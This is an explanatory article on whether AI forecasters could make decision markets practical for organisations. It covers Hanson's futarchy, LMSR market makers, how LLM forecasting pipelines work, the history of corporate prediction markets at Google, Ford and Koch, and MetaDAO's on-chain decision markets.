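# Could AI forecasters make decision markets workable for institutions?

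## What are decision markets and AI forecasters?

A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each option an organisation is considering. The organisation uses the prices to inform or determine its choice. The economist Robin Hanson proposed the idea in 1996, but organisations have rarely tried it, partly because few people will bet on the narrow questions an organisation needs answered. An AI forecaster is a language model, usually with search tools and a fixed research procedure, that gives probabilities for future events. It can answer these narrow questions on demand for a few dollars each. If its operator also lets it place bets, it becomes an AI trader.

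Suppose a firm making kitchen appliances must decide by the end of January whether to launch a countertop oven. Its directors want next year's operating profit to exceed $50 million. The oven might sell well, or it might use up the marketing budget and take sales from the firm's older models. Engineers, sales staff and accountants each have some of the information needed to predict how the launch would affect profit.

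### From a price to a choice

The simplest tool for pooling what they know is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The firm could issue a contract that pays $1 if profit exceeds $50 million and nothing otherwise. An employee who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain by buying at any price below 70 cents or selling at any price above it. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody expects enough profit from further trading. Managers can then read a price of 58 cents as a probability of about 58%. The probability is approximate because traders who dislike risk or have little money stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate.

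The directors cannot use that price to decide whether to launch the oven, because it mixes futures in which the firm launches it with futures in which it doesn't. They need conditional contracts, which are bets on an outcome that the organiser cancels and refunds unless a stated condition is met. Suppose an employee pays 62 cents for a contract on the profit target, conditional on a launch. If the directors drop the oven, she gets her 62 cents back. If they launch it, she receives $1 if profit passes $50 million, a gain of 38 cents, and loses her 62 cents if profit falls short.

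If L is the chance of a launch, s is the chance of hitting the target given a launch, and p is the price, her expected gain is L × (s − p), which is positive whenever s is greater than p. She can therefore trade on her view of the oven without guessing what the directors will do, and the price should settle near s. But a small chance of launch shrinks her expected gain and gives her less reason to trade.

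A second market takes bets on the same target but cancels them if the firm does launch. If the price is 62 cents in the first market and 55 cents in the second, traders put the firm's chance of hitting the target seven percentage points higher with the oven than without it. Hanson first posted the idea on a page called *Policy Markets*, using the 1996 US presidential election as an example. One set of bets on war would stand only if Bill Clinton won and another only if he lost, and the gap between their prices would help inform voters' choice.

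The same page has a way to avoid the paperwork of cancelling bets. The organiser issues four assets, each worth $1 in exactly one combination of decision and outcome. For the oven, their prices might be these:

| | Profit above $50 million | Profit of $50 million or less | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm launches | 24.8 cents | 15.2 cents | 40 cents |
| Firm does not launch | 33 cents | 27 cents | 60 cents |

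Dividing 24.8 by 40 gives the 62% for a launch, and dividing 33 by 60 gives the 55% for no launch. The first column adds up to 57.8 cents, which matches the price of the plain contract to the nearest cent.

### Forecasting, advising and deciding

An organisation can give such prices more or less authority. When the firm uses the plain contract, priced at 58 cents, it is only forecasting, perhaps to plan its borrowing. Most existing markets are used this way. Hanson complained that traders in the Iowa Electronic Markets bet on who would win American elections and not on what would follow.

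If the directors weigh the prices of 62 and 55 cents against everything else they know, they are using a decision market for advice. They could go further and commit in advance to launching whenever the first price is at least five cents higher than the second. Their only remaining job would then be to choose the goal.

Hanson calls that last arrangement "futarchy" when a government adopts it. Citizens vote on goals, and decision markets choose the policies that best serve them. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that elected representatives define and manage a measure of national welfare, and that a proposal become law when a betting market clearly estimates that it would raise that measure. The estimate has to be clear because small gaps between two prices may be noise.

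The choice of measure also matters. An oven that loses money for a year and earns it back over the next five would fail a test based on next year's profit. *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, reports its system's estimates of what would happen to eight large companies if their boards kept or replaced the chief executive. For Tesla, the median forecast of earnings per share three years out was $2.35 with Elon Musk and $2.33 without him. The median forecast of the share price was $430 with him and $320 without him. A board that had committed to deciding by share price would therefore keep Musk, while one deciding by earnings per share would have little reason to prefer either option.

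Hanson's *My Best Idea* (2026) dates his interest in betting markets on questions outside finance to about 1988, when he was working in Silicon Valley. He called them idea futures, and by 1990 he was publicly proposing them as a way to settle scientific disputes. At first he had in mind the topics that pundits argue about. Then, as a graduate student at Caltech, he learned the standard way to calculate the value of information, which depends on whether the information could change a decision. He concluded that markets would be most useful for estimating the results of specific choices, and he posted that idea on 25 April 1996. His article "Decision Markets" followed in 1999. The word futarchy was in use by September 2000, when *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) proposed betting markets as a society's main common source on matters of fact.

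### A market that works with one trader

A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers. If only a dozen employees care about the oven, someone who wants to buy may find nobody selling. Such a market is thin, meaning it has too few traders or too little money for its price to be informative. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) explains a deeper difficulty. In a market where traders only win from each other, a rational trader should refuse every offer, because anyone willing to take the other side probably knows something the trader doesn't.

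An automated market maker deals with both problems. It is a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone, at a bounded loss paid by a sponsor. The sponsor's loss is the traders' gain, so rational people have a reason to take part. The standard formula is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. Let qᵢ be the number of $1 contracts on outcome i that traders hold. The program keeps a running total of what they have paid, using the cost function

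C(q) = b log Σ exp(qᵢ/b),

where log is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all outcomes. Someone whose purchase changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of outcome i at any moment is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b),

so the prices of all outcomes add up to $1.

In our example, the market conditional on a launch has two outcomes (target hit or missed) and b = $100. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) used the same settings in experiments with AI traders. Both prices start at 50 cents. An engineer who buys 50 "hit" contracts pays $28.09, about 56 cents each, and raises the price of "hit" to 62 cents.

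The parameter b sets liquidity, or how much people can buy or sell before the price moves far. The engineer's 50 contracts would have moved the price to only 51 cents with b = $1,000, but to 99 cents with b = $10. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science", since a low value lets a trivial trade swing the price and a high one barely lets the price move.

A higher b also increases the sponsor's greatest possible loss, which is b ln n with n outcomes and equal starting prices. For b = $100 and two outcomes, that is $69.31. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) has a short proof. If outcome i happens, the sponsor owes traders qᵢ dollars and has collected C(q) − C(0). The sum inside C(q) includes the term exp(qᵢ/b), so C(q) is at least qᵢ, and the sponsor loses at most C(0), which equals b ln n. If traders bought 500 "hit" contracts and the firm hit its target, they would have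 paid $431.36 for a payout of $500, and the sponsor would lose $68.64. Running the second market, for no launch, does not increase the greatest possible loss, because the firm will reverse every trade in one of the two markets.

The engineer's gain or loss can also be seen as a score for her change to the probability, which is why the rule is called a "scoring rule". If the firm launches and hits the target, she gains $21.91, which is 100 × ln(0.622/0.5). If it launches and misses, she loses $28.09, which comes from 100 × ln(0.378/0.5). In effect, the sponsor pays her for improving the probability and charges her for making it worse. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that any number of people can take turns revising the probability, at no more cost to the sponsor than paying one person for the final estimate. The rule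 therefore works for a crowd or for a single forecaster, who need not be human.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster starts with a precisely worded question, such as whether the firm's audited operating profit for the year will exceed $50 million if it launches the oven by 1 March. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI forecasters, publishes the instructions for its own simple ones. The model receives the question, the exact criteria for settling it, some background, a summary of recent news and today's date. Before giving a probability, it must write down how much time remains, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. Metaculus also tells the model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

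Stronger systems do much more research. A system run by the company Cassi AI led the public ForecastBench ranking in July 2026. That month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared the best systems with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Cassi's system first breaks a question into sub-questions. For the oven, these might be how often comparable launches met their sales targets, what rivals plan for the spring, and where steel prices are heading. It turns the sub-questions into search queries, retrieves current material, and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number.

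Search works better as a loop than as a single step, because one finding suggests the next query. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system that takes up to ten steps per question and after each one updates a short record of the probability, the evidence for and against, and the points still open. One test question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the probability started at 50% and dropped to 5% after the first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model found the presidential order and evidence that Google Maps had already changed its label, then stayed there for seven steps of inconclusive searching. The model finally submitted 28% after taking into account that the site's maps are fixed images that someone must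 redraw by hand. The correct answer was no. The other four runs of the same model on this question did not take the fixed maps into account, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%.

Such scatter is normal, so developers run the procedure several times and combine the results. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, 86% of the winning entries in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament did so. It is less clear how best to combine them. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to read all the forecasts and pick a final number did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervising model that looked for points of disagreement and ran new searches to resolve them. When Murphy tried a version of that method on ForecastBench questions, the plain average did better.

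Some systems finish with a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models gave probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 60% where 85% was warranted, so they moved the final probabilities further from 50%. Doubling the logarithm of the odds, for example, turns 60% into 69%. Newer models may not need this correction. Murphy found no clear overall gain from such corrections with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Cassi skips the step.

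The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions, and lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives the oven a 62% chance of meeting its profit target, the score is 0.38², or 0.144, if it does and 0.62², or 0.384, if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. On the WorldAtlas question, Murphy's average of 57% did worse than that, scoring 0.325, while the lone 28% scored 0.078. One question proves little, and over the 400 questions in Murphy's main test, accuracy improved as he averaged more runs. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, so if the directors drop the oven, nobody will learn how good the 62% forecast was.

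These systems often rely on human bettors. Where a public market already covers a question, Murphy's system starts from the market price, which substantially improves its accuracy. Cassi also adjusts its forecasts towards the crowd's, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* puts the benefit at nearly 0.01 on the Brier score. No public market covers the oven or most other questions a firm would ask about its own decisions, so the systems would have to forecast these without a market price to start from.

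An institution can get an estimate for each option cheaply. FutureSearch's system researched both branches of the keep-or-replace question together, for all eight companies, in about twenty minutes for about $30.

### The obstacles

That price does not remove the reasons decision markets stayed rare, the most familiar of which is thin participation. An automated market maker guarantees a price, but the price carries information only if informed people trade, and attracting them costs money. AI traders could fill the gap, provided each adds something to the others' estimates.

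Manipulation is a worry because prices in a small market are cheap to move. In the example above, $28.09 was enough to raise the launch price from 50 cents to 62. A project manager whose job depends on the oven might willingly spend that much, especially since the firm would refund the money if it decided against launching. But every distorted price also gives other traders a chance to profit by pushing it back.

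Private information is knowledge that particular people hold and that a search cannot find. If the oven's door hinge keeps failing in the laboratory, the engineers know it, but a forecaster searching the web would not find it. FutureSearch concedes that, in its own exercise, a board knows things about its chief executive that an outside forecaster cannot see, though the board could supply them.

The gap between correlation and cause is a subtler problem. Suppose the directors will launch only if a large retailer places an early order. A launch would then be evidence of strong demand, and the launch price would be high even if the oven itself added nothing to profit. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson calls this distortion decision selection bias and attributes it to news that arrives after traders set the price but before the organisation decides. He thinks careful timing can avoid it, while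 his critics think the defect is more basic.

Among the obstacles, Hanson stresses institutional reluctance. He writes in *My Best Idea* that decisions inside organisations are usually political, and that for most of thirty years he struggled to find any organisation willing to run trials to work out the details. He dates the first trials to the last few years.

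## Why did companies stop running internal prediction markets?

Although few organisations have let markets guide their decisions, many companies have let employees bet on ordinary forecasts, such as whether a product will ship on time. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report by the forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, lists more than two dozen well-known organisations that have tried this, including Boeing, Goldman Sachs, Intel, Microsoft and Siemens. They wrote it in October 2021 for Upstart, a lending company that was considering its own market, and advised against one. Most of the markets they looked into were short-lived and did not become part of the firms' business.

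When researchers compared internal prediction markets with the companies' own forecasts, the markets were usually more accurate. If that evidence holds up, poor forecasts don't explain why companies stopped running the markets, and better forecasts alone would not have kept them running.

### How accurate were the markets?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which uses trading records from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a privately owned producer of fuels, chemicals and building materials. (The version published in 2015 refers to Koch only as "Firm X".) The two economists chose these companies because their markets were among the largest they knew of and differed in almost every other respect.

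| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| Number who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Main questions | Company goals, outside events, fun topics | Weekly car sales, appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
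| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Lottery for a few $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Market's squared error against the company expert's | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

The last row compares mean squared error, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as car sales.

Ford offers the toughest comparison because it employs professionals to forecast weekly sales, and its factories use their forecasts to order parts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared the official forecasts for six vehicle lines over 13 weeks with the market's estimates from just before each forecast's release. Most traders could not see the official forecasts, so they were not simply copying them. The paper's headline result is that the market's error was about a quarter lower. With only 78 forecasts to compare, though, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

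Google and Koch had no official forecasts to compare with their markets, so the economists used the judgement of whoever had helped design the contracts. Before opening a market on the number of Gmail users, for example, the organisers asked the Gmail product manager to divide the possible results into five ranges that seemed equally likely. The middle of the third range is roughly the manager's best guess. Traders beat these guesses within the first day, and here the samples are large enough to rule out luck. But a manager setting ranges for a market probably worked less hard than Ford's forecasters. The evidence is therefore strong that markets beat an expert's casual guess, but only suggestive that they beat a professional forecast.

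Hewlett-Packard's market was older and much smaller. In the late 1990s, the company worked with Caltech researchers to forecast printer sales, in what IFTF, a forecasting institute, calls the earliest corporate experiments. Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott published the results in 2002. According to a summary by Yagudin and colleagues, trading was thin but the market still beat the company's own predictions. In another small market, at Siemens, traders were sure a software project would miss its deadline when the firm's planning tools still showed it could be met. Each market had between 20 and 60 traders.

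Successes like these are more likely to be published than failures. Yagudin and colleagues think the academic literature gives a distorted picture because researchers who lose interest in markets rarely write about why. Strumpf (2009), in *Introduction to Special Issue on Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets*, similarly complained that glowing press stories usually rested on one or two cases. Cowgill had helped create Google's market as an employee, which gave him unusual access but also a stake in the findings. He and Zitzewitz still reported many flaws.

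### Optimism at work

The clearest flaw in Google's markets was optimism. Traders paid too much for contracts on outcomes good for the company, especially projects finishing on schedule. After allowing for other biases, a $1 contract on meeting a deadline cost about 24 cents more than it was worth. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz found no clear optimism in the markets on product quality or demand, and traders were slightly pessimistic about events outside the company.

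Employees might overstate their own projects' prospects to impress the boss. Team members and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, and they did lean towards optimism. But some of the optimism seems sincere. After a day on which Google's share price rose 2%, prices for good outcomes were 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, though the effect soon disappeared. New recruits, most of them straight from university, were especially optimistic. They may not yet have learned that Google's deadlines were often goals rather than forecasts.

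Other employees corrected much of this optimism. Programmers and staff at the larger offices tended to bet against the optimists and earned higher returns. People with good records kept trading, while those who did badly tended to drop out. By the end of the period, the optimism had essentially disappeared.

That improvement took more than two years, so a firm that closes its market after a six-month trial never benefits from it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz say that markets forecast well "at least after participants gain sufficient experience". A market's accuracy therefore depends partly on how long it runs, and a company that judges one by its first few months sees it when it is least accurate.

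Ford's markets on new features show how inaccurate prices can be in those early months. Employees bet on whether a focus group would show enough interest in a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, at a given price. Market prices started at 50 cents and stayed much too high for features with only lukewarm support among staff. In the 15 days the economists could study, such features seem never to have reached the required level of interest.

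Ford then changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price instead of the focus group's verdict. Traders now had to guess what other traders would think, and their guesses were no longer checked against any outside result. Cowgill and Zitzewitz left these later markets out of their analysis.

Yet these markets came closer than any others in the study to guiding a product decision. Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bicycle carrier because of the trading. The bias makes those rejections easier to defend than an approval would have been, since a feature with a low price was probably even less popular than the price implied. The markets were not quite decision markets in the sense used here, because Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never had to cancel a bet.

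### How the markets ended

A few Google employees started the company's first market, Prophit, as a side project. Its prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website, and senior people noticed them. Google had aimed to hire a particular executive for six quarters in a row and failed each time. Traders gave the next attempt poor odds. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then rethought what sort of candidate it wanted and made the hire that quarter.

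Although this market helped the company, traders who correctly saw that the search was failing lost their bets because the executives acted on their forecast. In an online discussion of Google's markets, one reader argued that informed people would learn to avoid questions where management can read the price and change course. A conditional contract would have helped, because a bet that the hire would fail if the job description stayed the same would have been refunded once management changed it.

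Prophit was abandoned despite its success. Dan Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, dates this to 2011 and adds that American gambling law had blocked a plan to launch it publicly. (Schwarz worked at Google from 2014 to 2022 and now runs FutureSearch, so he has a commercial interest in AI forecasts.) According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it. Yagudin and colleagues also link the end of Google's market to the departure of its main advocates.

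In 2020, amid the uncertainty of the pandemic, another group of employees started a second market, Gleangen. According to Astral Codex Ten, 10,000 employees made 175,000 predictions on it. Anyone could write a question, but this usually went badly because few people can word one so that everyone will later agree on the answer.

The bigger problem was the questions people asked. Schwarz recalls questions about whether Google would build language models into Gmail by spring 2023, and about the size of Google's next model. Executives would have preferred to know when Microsoft would build such models into Outlook, and how large the next GPT would be. They had other ways to learn about Gmail. Schwarz added in the same discussion that acting on forecasts of a company's own progress means dealing with complicated operations and the "moral mazes" that managers face, while forecasts about competitors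 avoid almost all of that.

Companies that run internal prediction markets usually struggle both to attract enough traders and to turn forecasts into decisions. Gleangen attracted more traders than most firms could hope for, but still had trouble turning their forecasts into decisions. Adding AI traders would have increased participation, which was already high.

Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped running its market when its collaboration with Caltech ended. The Caltech researchers had supplied the expertise and much of the reason for running the market, and Yagudin and colleagues found no sign that the company continued it without them.

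Ford's history is better evidence of the resources needed to run a prediction market than of why companies closed theirs. Ford first built its own system, which HPCwire (2011) describes as very resource-heavy, and in 2009 switched to software hosted by a supplier, Inkling. By February 2011 more than 1,300 employees in the United States and Europe were taking part, according to InternetNews' *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market*. Ford's own account, *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market* (2013), reports that some predictions tracked real results closely and others only weakly. It also reports that traders' comments were useful in themselves and that the market let information get around bureaucratic limits. The paper ends with advice to other firms on writing questions, motivating traders and protecting confidential information, which suggests that these tasks took the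 most work, but it gives no reason for closing a market.

Koch's market lasted longest. It was still open after almost five years, when Cowgill and Zitzewitz's data ended. A senior manager in strategic planning had started it, partly to teach colleagues to think in probabilities, and all but one of the people he invited took part. Its prices were also the most accurate of the three firms' from the start. About 96% of its questions were about the outside world, so a low price hardly ever embarrassed a colleague. That may be why the market survived, and it fits Schwarz's lesson from Google, but one firm is not enough evidence to prove it.

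### Why firms gave up

Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that firms fail to adopt prediction markets than they are in any explanation. When a reader of the report's online version asked how likely it was that their list of requirements missed the main reason, Lifland said 25%. More than half of that 25% was for the possibility that companies were wrong to stop. A Twitter poll about the main reason favoured political disruption, but Hanson, who champions that explanation, had shared the poll with his followers.

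A shortage of traders is the explanation that AI could address most directly, but the evidence for it is mixed. A commenter on the report recalls Schwarz recommending more than 10,000 employees for a market to have enough active traders, and few firms are that large. But Koch's market worked with 57 frequent traders, and the Hewlett-Packard and Siemens markets worked with similar numbers. A small market can forecast well if its members keep trading. Keeping them trading is harder, and Koch's market had a senior manager's support.

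Employees' time is also expensive. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that a single market costs $1,000 to $40,000 in wages if 20 employees, paid $50 to $500 an hour, each spend one to four hours on it. They guessed that Google's market took $1.5 million in wages, but their range ran from $50,000 to $15 million, which suggests that nobody had kept track. Google's prize money over the ten quarters that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied would have come to about $100,000.

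A company might pay for a prediction market if it could see a return. But a market can improve decisions without anyone noticing, because managers rarely learn what would have happened without it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test for a benefit at Google by randomly choosing which company goals got a market and checking whether those goals turned out better. They calculated that even Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect. If the benefit couldn't be detected at Google, managers cutting costs at other companies would have had little reason to keep their markets.

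The forecasts may often have brought no benefit for companies to see. A sales forecast helps a manufacturer plan its stock, but does not by itself increase sales. Learning that a project will be late is of little use if the team is already working as fast as it can. INFORMS (2011), the operations research society, advised firms to start by asking what resolving each uncertainty would be worth. Schwarz still considers question writing a major bottleneck. He told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that most questions are too trivial, because every good forecaster gives the same answer after half an hour of research. A question is useful if further research keeps changing a forecaster's mind.

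Decision markets partly solve this problem, because each question starts from a choice somebody has to make, such as whether to launch the oven. But few firms used them. Such questions made up 2% of Google's markets and 32% of Ford's, and Ford's were the ones whose forecasts about the features were so inaccurate.

Managers may also have disliked the forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a very public debacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not name it, but they expect most readers to have heard of it.

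Companies may have stopped running internal prediction markets for several reasons. A chief executive who expects a disappointing result may prefer that nobody measure it in advance. Management may already have known about the problem, in which case the market mostly spread the bad news among staff. Or the price may have created inside information, which would legally oblige the company to restrict employees' share trading or tell investors early. Google acknowledged this legal problem. It ran markets on more than 60% of its quarterly goals but left out those that mattered most to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions.

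The final complaint is that betting is bad for morale. Yagudin and colleagues collect several versions of it. Markets turn many participants into losers, and employees start to root for their bets instead of for the company. Staff who are less comfortable with numbers may see the prizes as another privilege for insiders. These worries are plausible, but they come from argument and general experience of office life, and nobody seems to have measured morale before and after opening a market.

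| Cause | How good is the evidence? | Forecasts or organisation? | Could an AI forecaster remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few traders | Mixed. Koch did well with 57, and Gleangen struggled with thousands | Forecasts | Yes, if AI traders add information of their own |
| Staff time | The cost is certain, its size a rough guess | Organisation | Mostly, though people must still choose and settle the questions |
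| Questions nobody could act on | Fairly good. Schwarz describes it first-hand | Organisation | Partly, since asking more questions becomes cheap |
| Champions who left | Good on timing at Google, weaker at Hewlett-Packard | Organisation | Partly, since there is less for a champion to maintain |
| Managers who preferred control | Four closures or restrictions, all at unnamed firms | Organisation | No |
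| Divisions that guarded information | Good. Google kept its most sensitive goals out | Both | Only if the firm lets the AI see the data |
| Social disruption | Weak. Mostly argument | Organisation | Partly. Colleagues no longer bet against each other, but bad news still hurts |

The causes overlap. For instance, a champion's departure probably ends a market only when nobody else finds it useful. Gleangen's example suggests that the lack of a user mattered more than the founder's absence, and an AI forecaster needs a user just as much.

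### What replacing the traders would change

An AI forecaster would remove most of the labour. It does not need raffles or leaderboards, and it can produce forecasts on the first day, without waiting for employees to learn to trade. If the oven question is badly worded, the firm can fix it and get a new forecast for a few dollars.

But employees brought private information to these markets. At Google, programmers and others close to the work corrected the optimists. An AI forecaster might predict whether a project will meet its deadline from how often similar projects run late. That may well be more accurate than the team's own hopes, but the forecaster would lack the employees' private information. Someone would have to approve giving it internal documents, and a division with a lot to hide has little reason to agree.

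Search-based forecasts work better for questions like Koch's, because most of the evidence on commodity prices and elections is public. In 2021, Yagudin and colleagues were already recommending that Upstart send such questions to outside forecasting platforms. So AI can most easily take over forecasting the questions that caused companies the least trouble. Schwarz went further, telling Collier that chatbots are quickly eroding the value of prediction markets as a whole.

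The Upstart report started an argument that bears on how far cheap forecasts would overcome the organisational causes. Sempere pointed out that companies willingly buy machine-learning forecasts of sales, supply chains and staff turnover. He reasoned that if managers feared accurate predictions, they would refuse these too, so high running costs and limited usefulness explain the failure of markets better than office politics does. A reader objected that such software doesn't threaten executives, because it forecasts things nobody expects them to predict, and presumably not every employee can see the results. The reply was that some of these products forecast staff retention and project timelines, which managers are responsible for.

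That reply does not rebut the point about visibility. A manager who receives a private warning that a project is running late can act on it, question it or quietly ignore it. When the same warning appears as a price on the company's home page, everyone knows that the manager has seen it. Cheap AI forecasts should make new markets attractive if companies dropped the old ones because of cost. But if companies dropped them because the forecasts were so visible, they may welcome AI forecasts as private advice and still refuse a decision market, however many AI traders are willing to bet in it.

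## What happened when organisations let markets decide?

At Google and Ford, managers could read a market's forecast and then ignore it. A few organisations have removed that option by writing software that acts on the market's price. Nearly all are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which keep their funds and rules on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls. Members own tokens, which can be traded like shares, and usually vote on how to spend the DAO's money. Weiss (2026) reports in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* that voting has disappointed even some investors in the industry. One of them, Ali Yahya of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that DAOs had spent ten years learning "the hard way that direct democracy is a bad idea".

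DAOs are a more convenient place than governments to try futarchy, because a DAO's token has a price at every moment and most holders want it to rise. A government would first have to agree on a measure of national welfare.

### How MetaDAO decides

MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, governs itself by decision markets and supplies the software to other DAOs. Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* sums up its goal as "to make number go up", where the number is the price of its token, META.

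Anyone can submit a proposal, which consists of a written case and code that runs if the proposal passes, for example to pay a team of developers. The software then opens two markets in META. Trades in the pass market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the fail market count only if it fails.

A blockchain cannot undo a completed trade, so MetaDAO achieves the same effect by splitting each deposit into pass-dollars and fail-dollars, much as Hanson's four assets did. Suppose a trader deposits $630 and receives 630 of each. She thinks META will be worth $7 if the proposal passes, and it trades at $6.30 in the pass market, so she swaps her pass-dollars for 100 pass-META and keeps the fail-dollars. If the proposal passes, her pass-META become 100 real META tokens and the fail-dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass-META become worthless and she exchanges the fail-dollars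 for her original $630.

The software averages each market's price over the whole trading period and compares the two. If the averages are $6.30 for pass and $6.05 for fail, the pass price is 4.1% higher. That would not have been enough to pass a proposal in early 2024, when trading lasted ten days and the required margin was 5%. In a later case described in Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading lasted three days and the margin was 3%. Each DAO can choose its own settings, according to Alea Research.

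When the pass price is averaged over three days, doubling it for one hour would raise the average by only 1.4%. But genuine news that arrives on the last afternoon also has little effect.

A fail market is needed because the ordinary price of META already reflects the chance that the proposal will pass. Delphi Digital explains this using a failed proposal to build a product called Futard.io. If traders in the example above thought the proposal had a 50% chance of passing, META would sell for about $6.18, and the pass price would be only 2% higher. The gap would shrink further as approval became more likely.

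MetaDAO's bets also differ from the bets on the oven because no later event settles them, so nobody has to word a question or judge the result. Our trader ends up with tokens, and her profit depends on what she can sell them for. That price depends on what other traders think, which was the weakness of Ford's later markets. MetaDAO's tokens are less exposed to this problem, because holders can pass a proposal to close a DAO and share out its cash.

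People can still overrule the software. In a disclosure filing that Blockworks publishes, MetaDAO says a group of keyholders directed by its service company can remove or cancel proposals. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually, but *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that markets of this kind cannot yet do without human reviewers. The same filing lists Hanson as an adviser paid in META.

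### The record so far

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* counted 62 decisions in nine DAOs by about March 2025. From May 2024 onwards, people made 10,318 trades worth $2.26 million, an average of 246 trades and about $54,000 per proposal, or about $219 per trade. At Aave and Uniswap, two large DAOs with ordinary voting, each proposal drew more than 600 votes in 2024, and the average vote had more than $450,000 worth of tokens behind it, though voters do not risk their tokens by voting.

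Sanctum, one of the largest DAOs on Solana, had the highest turnout, with 1,648 people taking part in four decisions. That was more than Lido and Ethereum Name Service, two well-known DAOs with ordinary voting, attracted in all of 2024. But people expected Sanctum to give away tokens, and Galaxy warns that some may have traded in the hope of qualifying. Participation elsewhere was still low, partly because many DAOs kept their ordinary votes alongside the markets.

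Trading has been erratic since then. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* reports trading volume of $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.6 million in the fourth, while the number of DAOs launched through MetaDAO rose from two to eight. META's price also rose more than fivefold early in the fourth quarter, so some of the extra trading probably came from excitement about the tokens.

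Thin trading gives people little reason to study a proposal. MetaDAO's co-founder, who goes by Proph3t, says in Bankless' *How Futarchy Ends the Rug Pull Era* (2025) that even a badly wrong price is not worth correcting if the market has only a dollar of liquidity. MetaDAO therefore makes each new project put 20% of the dollars it raises into a pool for trading its own token, and the decision markets borrow from that pool.

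Galaxy gives no pass rate, but Pine Analytics' *The Bull Case for $META*, whose author recommends the token, describes how traders usually decide on different kinds of proposal. They nearly always approve changes to a team's monthly allowance and one-off spending on things like security audits. They also approve buybacks when a token trades for less than its share of the DAO's assets, and usually reject offers to buy tokens from the DAO below the market price.

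Most of these decisions take little foresight. If a DAO holds $1 for every token and the token sells for 80 cents, a buyback leaves more than $1 behind each remaining token. The spending approvals are harder to explain, because paying for an audit seems unlikely to raise a token's price by 3%. They may reflect a lenient margin or goodwill towards the team. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that traders notice a mispriced token, but much weaker evidence that they can judge a business plan.

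### Attempts to buy a decision

In early 2024, Ben Hawkins proposed that MetaDAO create 1,500 new tokens and sell them to him for $50,000, or about $33 each. The market price was $55 to $60, so he was asking for a discount worth $32,500 to $40,000 at the other holders' expense. According to Helius, he committed more than $250,000 to pushing up the pass price.

In Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, Proph3t describes how other traders responded. Hawkins was bidding about twice the market price for META, conditional on his proposal passing. The other traders doubted that selling him cheap tokens would double META's value, so they sold to him, expecting to buy back for less if the proposal passed. Their selling held the pass price down, and the proposal failed. His second attempt, for 500 tokens, also failed.

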